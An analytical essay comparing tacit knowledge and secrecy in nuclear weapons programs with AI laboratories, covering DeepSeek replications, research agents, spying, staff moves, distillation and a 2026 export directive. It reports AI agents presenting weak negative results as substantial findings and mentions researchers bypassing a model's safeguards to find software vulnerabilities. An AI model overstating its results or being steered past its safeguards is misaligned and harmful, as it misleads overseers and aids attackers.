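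Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge by the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is anything people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send to a stranger. MacKenzie and Spinardi count as tacit both skills that nobody could write down, such as riding a bicycle, and details that nobody has bothered to write down. The difference between these two kinds of tacit knowledge is important for AI.

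### What bomb designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They first point out that the wartime physicists badly underestimated the job. In April 1943, Robert Serber gave the first recruits at Los Alamos five lectures that already contained the basic idea of the bomb. Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought assembling a bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, reports that an early plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

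Most of the extra people worked on problems that had looked trivial. The physicists had expected the military to supply a gun that would fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun was both fast enough and light enough. A gun did not work at all for plutonium, because reactor-made plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons and would have started to react too early. The laboratory switched to implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium from all sides. Its staff then had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and to set them off almost simultaneously at every point.

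This history shows that building a bomb took much more than having the idea. It doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit, since the staff could have written down much of what they learned. Better evidence for tacit knowledge comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories.

By then, designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they did not fully trust them. One said the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. They used judgment to decide which parts of a simulation to believe, and they learned that judgment by working alongside senior colleagues. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had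 tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about fifty good designers.

Production depended on judgment too. Parts picked up small nicks and scratches, and designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, reviewed 150 to 200 such cases a month for each weapon system to decide which mattered. For one cruise missile warhead, workers could see when a metal surface was clean enough to bond, and no instrument was as good at detecting this.

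These designers were making light, efficient warheads, in which small errors can ruin the result. A country's first bomb can be heavy and wasteful, so it may need much less of this skill. Many of the designers also dreaded a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from tests.

### Programs that already had the plans

If tacit knowledge matters, a program that receives another's plans should still struggle. Even with Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* attributes this partly to skills that Soviet engineers had to develop for themselves. But most of the delay came from the shortage of uranium and plutonium.

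Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different bomb. The difference was partly deliberate. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the British changed the design because they feared their weapon might arm itself.

Dennis describes two cases in which a lack of fissile material cannot explain a weapons program's difficulties. When Livermore opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests still failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. However, the laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs, so it wasn't really copying Los Alamos. The other case is Pakistan. According to press reports, China gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up the program, because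 Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. This would be strong evidence if the details were better established and outsiders knew how quickly Pakistan would have succeeded without help.

He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", not a show stopper. A program without it will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. None of these cases supports a stronger claim.

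MacKenzie and Spinardi make the stronger claim that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If every country stopped designing and building them for about two generations, the people with the skills would die without training successors. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have the documents but would have to repeat much of the original learning. They qualify this heavily, because a later builder would know that a bomb was possible and roughly how hard it was, could borrow skills from the civilian nuclear industry, and might build a crude device fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also expects tacit knowledge to erode after disarmament, but he thinks a state determined to rearm no matter what it took could probably succeed.

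A smaller loss has already happened. Around 2000, the United States needed more of a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish its W76 warheads, but it had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and most of the workers who made it had left. The first new batches were faulty. According to Los Alamos's *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and a modern cleaning process was removing it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even thorough notes would have left it out. Engineers took years to solve the problem.

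### Three physicists and a library

The best-known evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964, managers at Livermore wanted to know whether a small country could design a nuclear bomb without access to secret information. They gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined the next year, and Pipkorn later left. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, the physicists could read only public literature and had to communicate with their oversight committee in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away.

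They could have designed a uranium gun much sooner but chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A senior designer, James Frank, later told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

The government has blacked out most of the technical evaluation, so outsiders can't check this. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that in the legible fragments Livermore's reviewers disagreed with the physicists' figures and thought their confidence in the yield was unwarranted. He suspects the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. In his view, the hard part of designing a bomb since 1945 has been knowing that it will work as intended, and the United States and the Soviet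 Union got that confidence from a very large number of test explosions.

Even on the optimistic reading, the experiment covered only design. Nobody made any plutonium, cast any explosives or assembled anything. An appendix to the final report estimated that production would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, several hundred employees, and around $10 million a year to run. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since Livermore had picked unusually good ones.

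So the experiment and the interviews are compatible. Good physicists can probably design a crude bomb on paper without meeting a weapons designer. Tacit knowledge matters more when people have to make the parts, build efficient weapons, or be confident in a design they cannot test. But the biggest obstacle for a new nuclear state is still fissile material, and the need for tacit knowledge slows the bomb's spread mainly by making that material harder to produce and use.

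### Skill that runs as code

In AI, the training program is both the design and much of the manufacture, because a computer carries it out as written. A blueprint still needs someone to machine the parts, who may do it badly. A rival who copies a training program and runs it with the same software and similar chips will get nearly the same results as its author did, even without understanding how it works.

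AI researchers also learn more from tests than weapons designers did. A weapons designer could not put instruments inside the bomb, but a researcher who tries an idea on a small model gets a score within hours or days and can look at any number inside the model along the way. People who can check their work this often learn faster, and they can find out which details matter and write them down.

Skill can move from people into tools, as it did in biology with PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first, PCR worked only in laboratories that had a technician with what Dennis calls "golden hands". Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. AI developers do something similar when they turn a difficult technique into a software library, though a library is usually free and takes minutes to download.

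But some of the skill stays with the people who have it, particularly in training large models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training the company's largest model on up to 16,384 chips. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Only three stoppages needed significant work by hand, because Meta had automated most of the recovery. A newcomer with the same training code but none of Meta's tools would lose a lot of time to such stoppages.

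The skill of choosing experiments is probably harder to pass on. One designer estimated that about one in twenty proposals at the weapons laboratories reached a nuclear test. AI laboratories also have more ideas than they can test, and they use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. Researchers who have watched many ideas fail have a sense of what is worth trying next, but papers seldom include the failures.

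### What DeepSeek's papers left out

DeepSeek's papers are a good place to look for these gaps, because the company described its methods in unusual detail and many people tried to follow them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's architecture, the number of chips, the length of training and the learning-rate schedule, and explains some difficult engineering.

One example is the arithmetic DeepSeek used in training. The company wanted to use 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones but less precise. Its engineers found that when the chips added up long lists of products of 8-bit numbers, they rounded the running total so coarsely that the error could reach nearly 2 percent. The engineers fixed this by moving the total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. A competitor might have spent weeks tracking down this problem, but anyone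 can read the solution in a minute. In February 2025, DeepSeek also released working code for this arithmetic and several other parts of its system.

The V3 paper omits the training data and a full account of what DeepSeek tried and abandoned, so a reader learns how to build one successful model but not how DeepSeek would respond if a different model started to go wrong.

The R1 paper is a better test, because other groups tried to repeat its central result. The Berkeley team that reproduced the basic effect for about $30 used a small model and a simple game. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried something much closer to the original. They applied the published method to a model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 30 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent with the same model.

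They then worked out what was going wrong. Part of the problem follows from the way the method compares each attempt with the group's average:

all eight attempts right: score − group average = 1 − 1 = 0

all eight attempts wrong: score − group average = 0 − 0 = 0

In both cases the model learns nothing, and as it improves, more and more problems become so easy that every attempt succeeds. The team replaced these problems with ones the model solved only some of the time. They also found that the model settled too early on one way of answering, so they loosened a limit on how much training could raise the probability of unlikely words. A third change stopped the training from penalizing sound reasoning just because it ran past the length limit. With these and a few other adjustments, the score rose to 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

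*DAPO* appeared eight weeks after the R1 paper. That is roughly how long the details missing from that paper delayed a well-equipped team, whereas training a weapons designer took five to ten years. It isn't clear that those details were tacit knowledge, since DeepSeek may have known them and left them out. Yu and colleagues published *DAPO*'s code and data, so nobody else had to repeat the work.

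Like the team that first made Fogbank, DeepSeek may not have known exactly which parts of its recipe a copier would need. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation in the formula gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard, and that dividing by the length of the answer encourages long wrong answers. Removing both divisions made the model's answers shorter without making them less accurate. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) matched DeepSeek's results on a model of the same size with an older algorithm and a simpler overall set-up. Unlike with Fogbank, outsiders found out what was essential within about two months, because they could run the experiment repeatedly.

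These replications have limits. The models had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion, and larger models tend to fail in new ways. The teams also started from a good base model that Alibaba had released for free, so they did not need the skill to build one.

Open-weight developers have been roughly four to ten months behind the leading models. That gap includes the time they spent learning to make ideas work, so a lack of skill cannot have delayed them by more than that. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, though its parent company had earlier experience with large clusters, and it released V3 at the end of 2024. For a group with enough chips and good engineers, the need for tacit knowledge probably adds a delay of months at most. The delay may be much longer for a group with neither, such as a small state with no AI industry, but hardly anyone has measured this.

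### Engineering by AI agents

AI systems now do a large share of the engineering in AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. OpenAI said in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Both claims come from companies that sell these systems. The share of code is also a poor measure of skill, because people still decide what to build. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page report on the model doesn't mention its contribution.

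MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge depends on skill existing only in people. A trained model has skills that nobody has written out as instructions, but they are stored in a file. If the model can do the work of an experienced engineer, a laboratory can acquire that engineer's skill by downloading or renting the model.

Kirgis and colleagues set out to test how much of the skill this covers. They found two good papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. They gave the main research question of each to an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

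The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed direction after that, and spent less than half of their budget for model use. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats and did not redesign the experiments.

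Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's writing. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The agents seem to lack something like the judgment that weapons designers described, a sense of which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

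The test is harder than copying a known method, though. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a question, whereas a rival with a stolen or published method already has the answer. The rival needs an agent that can write the code, run it, compare the score with a known target and fix whatever is wrong. Agents are much better at tasks like this. Kirgis and colleagues list several studies in which agents did well at improving a score on a fixed measure, including one in which they beat the human speed record for training a small language model.

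If that carries over to larger models, AI agents will reduce the practical skill a rival needs to use a leaked idea. Yu and colleagues, for example, spent eight weeks debugging toward a clear target, DeepSeek's score of 47. The agents were worst at judging which approach is worth pursuing, and a rival with a leaked method doesn't need them to do that. So agents may make secrecy about methods more valuable, because a rival who learns a secret can use it sooner. This is still partly a guess, because none of these tests had an agent keep a training job running on thousands of chips, where much of the remaining skill lies.

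For now, a rival can copy code, rent an AI agent and rediscover missing details by experiment, but it can't easily acquire another laboratory's sense of what to try next. The quickest way to acquire that judgment is to hire someone who has it.

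## How well commercial laboratories keep secrets

AI companies routinely hire one another's researchers, and they sell access to their best models to almost anyone who will pay. Manhattan Project scientists could not openly leave for a rival program, and the project did not sell outsiders access to its work. The Soviet Union still had the design of the plutonium bomb before the first test, so even with these advantages the project did not keep its secrets very well.

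### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, compartmentalized it so heavily that most of its more than 100,000 workers did not know before Hiroshima that they were helping to build a bomb. Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held weekly talks where scientists from different groups discussed each other's problems, because he thought the work would otherwise go too slowly. Groves disliked the talks but allowed them. An AI company that adopted RAND's higher security levels would also have to choose between limiting what its researchers share with each other and letting them work faster.

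Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Germany and former activist in its Communist Party, arrived in late 1943 with a group of British scientists. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion in New York and then, from August 1944, on implosion at Los Alamos. These jobs taught him a good deal about both making fissile material and using it, so he did not have to break in anywhere to get that information.

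Ted Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he offered to help the Soviet Union in 1944. He also passed on information about implosion. A second source was valuable because Soviet officials worried that American agents had planted false information. *Spies* (2009), by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, estimates that the Soviet Union obtained about 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project, though known spies made up far less than one in a thousand of the project's employees.

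Alex Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that the Manhattan Project's security had several aims and achieved some of them. Germany and Japan learned little, and most of Congress and the public knew nothing. Security failed against the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. Groves especially feared that Congress would discover the cost and cut off the money. AI companies may similarly overlook foreign spies, since they have strong commercial reasons to stop leaks to competitors and journalists but weaker ones to look for spies.

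Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, roughly two or three years after its actual test. He has also suggested that they saved a year or two, and both figures are educated guesses. Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time at all, though they surely avoided a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's view seems more plausible, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

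Even a gain of two years can matter. Stalin had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but he agreed in 1950. Haynes and his co-authors think he did so partly because he expected the new Soviet bomb to deter the United States. The communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea also influenced him, so nobody can say that the war depended on the spies.

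A short list of known thefts from AI companies is weak evidence that few have happened, because spies can go undetected for years. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, more than four years after he gave away the plutonium bomb design, and only because codebreakers had read old Soviet messages. Hall escaped prosecution because a trial would have revealed that the Americans could read those messages. If a spy at an AI company went undetected for as long as Fuchs did, a theft in 2024 might not be discovered until 2028 or 2029.

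### Staff who change employers

An AI researcher can resign and legally take much of what she knows to a competitor, whereas a physicist who carried bomb designs from Los Alamos to another country risked prison or execution.

A California law dating from 1872 generally prevents employers from enforcing non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a competitor after leaving. Since 2024 the ban has expressly covered clauses signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are nearby. Trade secret law still forbids departing researchers from taking confidential files or disclosing specific secrets. But they will remember which experiments failed, and California courts do not let a former employer block a new job merely because the researchers would inevitably use what they know.

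In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence laboratory, reportedly offering some of them tens of millions of dollars or more. Mark Zuckerberg's memo announcing the team described one recruit as a co-creator of OpenAI's o-series, the reasoning models that began with o1. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI.

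Some researchers move to China. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google for a senior research job at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which later made him its chief AI scientist. Nobody has accused either man of taking anything confidential, but each brought years of experience of what works at a leading laboratory.

Companies do sue when they think someone has taken more than experience, but they can struggle to build a case against a competitor even after losing several people to it. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but let xAI revise it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing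 that OpenAI encouraged its recruits to steal anything, or that the recruits used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

Employers in some other places have more power to keep departing staff from joining rivals. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Open-weight models usually catch up with the leaders in less time than that, so many of the secrets those researchers knew would have lost much of their value by the time they started work again.

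California could allow similar noncompete clauses, but that might slow its own companies. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the state's ban on them helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, because ideas spread when engineers changed jobs. If he is right, the freedom to change jobs that lets secrets leak also helps explain why American laboratories are ahead.

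### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI company was of information about chips and data centres, not methods of training models. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Soviet spies collected about five times as many pages from the whole Manhattan Project, although page counts are a poor measure of value.

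The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, and a network card that lets machines in a data centre exchange data quickly. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding had taken know-how about hardware, which was closer to the plant engineering that the American government held back in 1945 than to a bomb design. It would help a rival get more out of its chips, but it did not cover how to build a better model.

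While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a document he circulated in November 2023 claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document was a pitch to investors, who had reason to want this to be true. Running large clusters takes a lot of practical skill, so Google's files alone might not have been enough.

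In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had such intent or knowledge when he copied the files. Prosecutors had cited Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023, months after the copying they had charged him with.

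The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that Chhabria thought it too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the American government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him.

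By comparison, a British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for their part in atomic spying. Few people would risk such penalties for money, so most of the Manhattan Project's spies acted from political conviction. Ding, however, wanted to run a company. More people may be tempted when a theft could be worth a fortune and the likely sentence is under a year.

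Ding's case is weak evidence of how often algorithmic ideas leak. Someone who copies thousands of pages leaves records that investigators can show a jury. If a researcher explains a training trick over dinner, prosecutors have no such records and would have to prove that the researcher disclosed something specific, valuable and secret. The thefts that reach court are therefore likely to involve bulky engineering documents, even if short ideas leak far more often.

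### Selling access to the model

When a company sells access to a model, competitors can study what the model can do and train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Nuclear weapons programs did not face this risk because they did not sell access to their weapons.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic said they had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. The traffic concentrated on what Claude did best, such as writing software and carrying out long tasks with tools.

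Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build the open Olmo models, tried to work out how much this would help. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The last column of this table applies his assumption to each company:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Share of total | Tokens |
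|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | 130 to 325 billion |

For comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to teach Olmo 3 to follow instructions. He concludes that MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but that the share collected by DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, was negligible.

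The MiniMax case also shows how quickly a follower can react. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible in all three cases, but it competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its account records.

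The NSA, CISA and FBI later accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, as well as the three companies Anthropic had named, in a joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. China denies wrongdoing. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the accusations as preparation for American export controls and sanctions aimed directly at models and algorithms.

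The agencies' account of DeepSeek is hard to follow. They write that it used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "R1 and V3". But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025 and kept using the V3 name until the end of the year, but they do not specify which versions. Even then, their dates would not fit, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out in late September.

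Most of the agencies' list is irrelevant as evidence about the original R1, the model that startled American policymakers in January 2025. The list does include GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available early enough for DeepSeek to have used them for that model. OpenAI has long alleged something similar. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

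### How much distillation explains

If Chinese AI development depends mainly on distillation, American companies could recover a large lead by stopping it. A writer for Just Security argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone, citing Anthropic's figures and a similar report by OpenAI to a House committee. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

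Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy analyst, thinks Washington exaggerates how much Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he accepts that distillation helps them start a model on reasoning. But he attributes R1's gain in efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he credits Moonshot with developing its own way of making many AI agents work together. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

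*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. It describes a stronger model's outputs as a very good starting point for training but far from the main source of Chinese progress. American laboratories get comparable material by paying people to write it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access to stronger models' outputs would be a temporary setback, and worst for independent companies, because large firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

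There is also a technical reason to doubt that distillation is enough. Lambert points out that another model's answers can't replace a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, and that generating those attempts takes most of the compute. A company can start by copying examples of good work, but it still needs its own chips and engineers for reinforcement learning. Chinese developers' published research shows that they are good at this stage.

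A company can distil a model without learning how its developers built it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats distillation as a way for laboratories with less compute to catch up but not to overtake. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert passes on Kevin Xu's suggestion that American companies might benefit from allowing distillation, because rivals who depend on copying may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. The suggestion is clever but risky, because a company can copy models and learn those techniques at the same time.

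Companies outside China also distill other companies' models. Asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk answered, "Partly." Lambert adds that Nvidia built its latest Nemotron models largely with outputs from Chinese open-weight models. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation vital to making open models. Fedasiuk's proposed sanctions therefore target companies that commit large-scale fraud to get access, rather than distillation itself.

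The evidence fits Fedasiuk's view better than the agencies'. Chinese companies clearly value this data, given the trouble they take to get it. But DeepSeek's published methods worked for other groups that started from different models, and the company appears to have taken the least from Claude. The benefit probably varies a lot between companies and over time, as Lambert argues, so a single answer for "China" is likely to be wrong.

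AI companies could protect themselves better by selling less. OpenAI already hides most of its models' reasoning from users, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's. A company could go further and offer its best model only inside its own products, where the company controls how people use the model. Lambert doubts that any leading company will do this, because other businesses pay to build on these models. Giving up those customers would also leave a company with less money for the chips and researchers that keep it ahead. The Manhattan Project didn't face this choice because the government funded it and it had nothing to sell.

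### The June 2026 directive

A government can also order a company to stop selling. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. It offered Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they were.

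The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed that the department sent the letter.

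The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, did so. If so, the order did not deny China any dangerous capability it lacked. But the finding comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

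The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never before to bar every foreigner from a product.

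On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls entirely. Both models were available again on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but the filter also refused more harmless requests. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company had also agreed to cooperate with the government on security for future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as an uneasy truce.

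The directive dealt with misuse of a finished model, not theft of the methods behind it. Foreign employees who lost access to Fable still knew what they had learned while building it. To protect those methods by nationality, a government would have to remove these people from the research, and the Manhattan Project suggests that doing so could miss spies and lose important scientists. A ban on foreigners would have excluded Fuchs, but not Hall, who was born in New York. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and became an American citizen only in 1944.

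The suspension also failed to keep Fable's outputs from Chinese developers, if the security agencies are right that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data to train Kimi K3. By 21 July, when the American treasury secretary was threatening sanctions in the dispute over K3, Anthropic had offered Fable to the public for only about 23 days, three in June and 20 in July. Moonshot must therefore have collected the data very quickly and used it late in K3's training, when most of the work on the model was probably complete.

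## Whether a rival needs hardware once or continuously

A country that has made enough plutonium for a bomb can shut down its reactor and still have the bomb. An AI developer that can't get more chips keeps the models it has already trained, but its competitors soon have better ones. If this difference is real, chip controls have an advantage over controls on uranium and plutonium, because a government can impose them late, or let them lapse for a year, and still slow a rival down. The difference mostly holds for countries that want to keep up with the best AI, but it is much weaker for anyone who wants one particular capability and doesn't need to improve on it.

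### The fixed threshold for a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost while making the bomb, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

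These numbers are less exact than they look. The IAEA uses them to decide how often its inspectors should visit, so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between inspections. They are not the minimum needed for a bomb, although many people think they are, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that NRDC, an American environmental group, has argued for cutting the figures to about an eighth, or about 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 of uranium-235.

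But wherever the true threshold for bomb material lies, it doesn't rise when other countries build better bombs. The IAEA published its uranium figures in 1980 and still uses them. The material also lasts, since plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in the late 1980s, and it still has thousands of warheads.

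A country that has the material can build a bomb quickly. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components takes 7 to 10 days, if the country has already built its workshops and tested the other parts. It takes 1 to 3 weeks from pure oxides and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. Hardware denial therefore has to work before a country gets enough material for a bomb. After that, it can only limit how many bombs the country builds.

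### The moving frontier in AI

AI has no fixed threshold like the 8 kilograms of plutonium, because what counts as a leading model depends on what everyone else has built. The leaders also keep using more compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, while estimates for wider groups of models are around fourfold.

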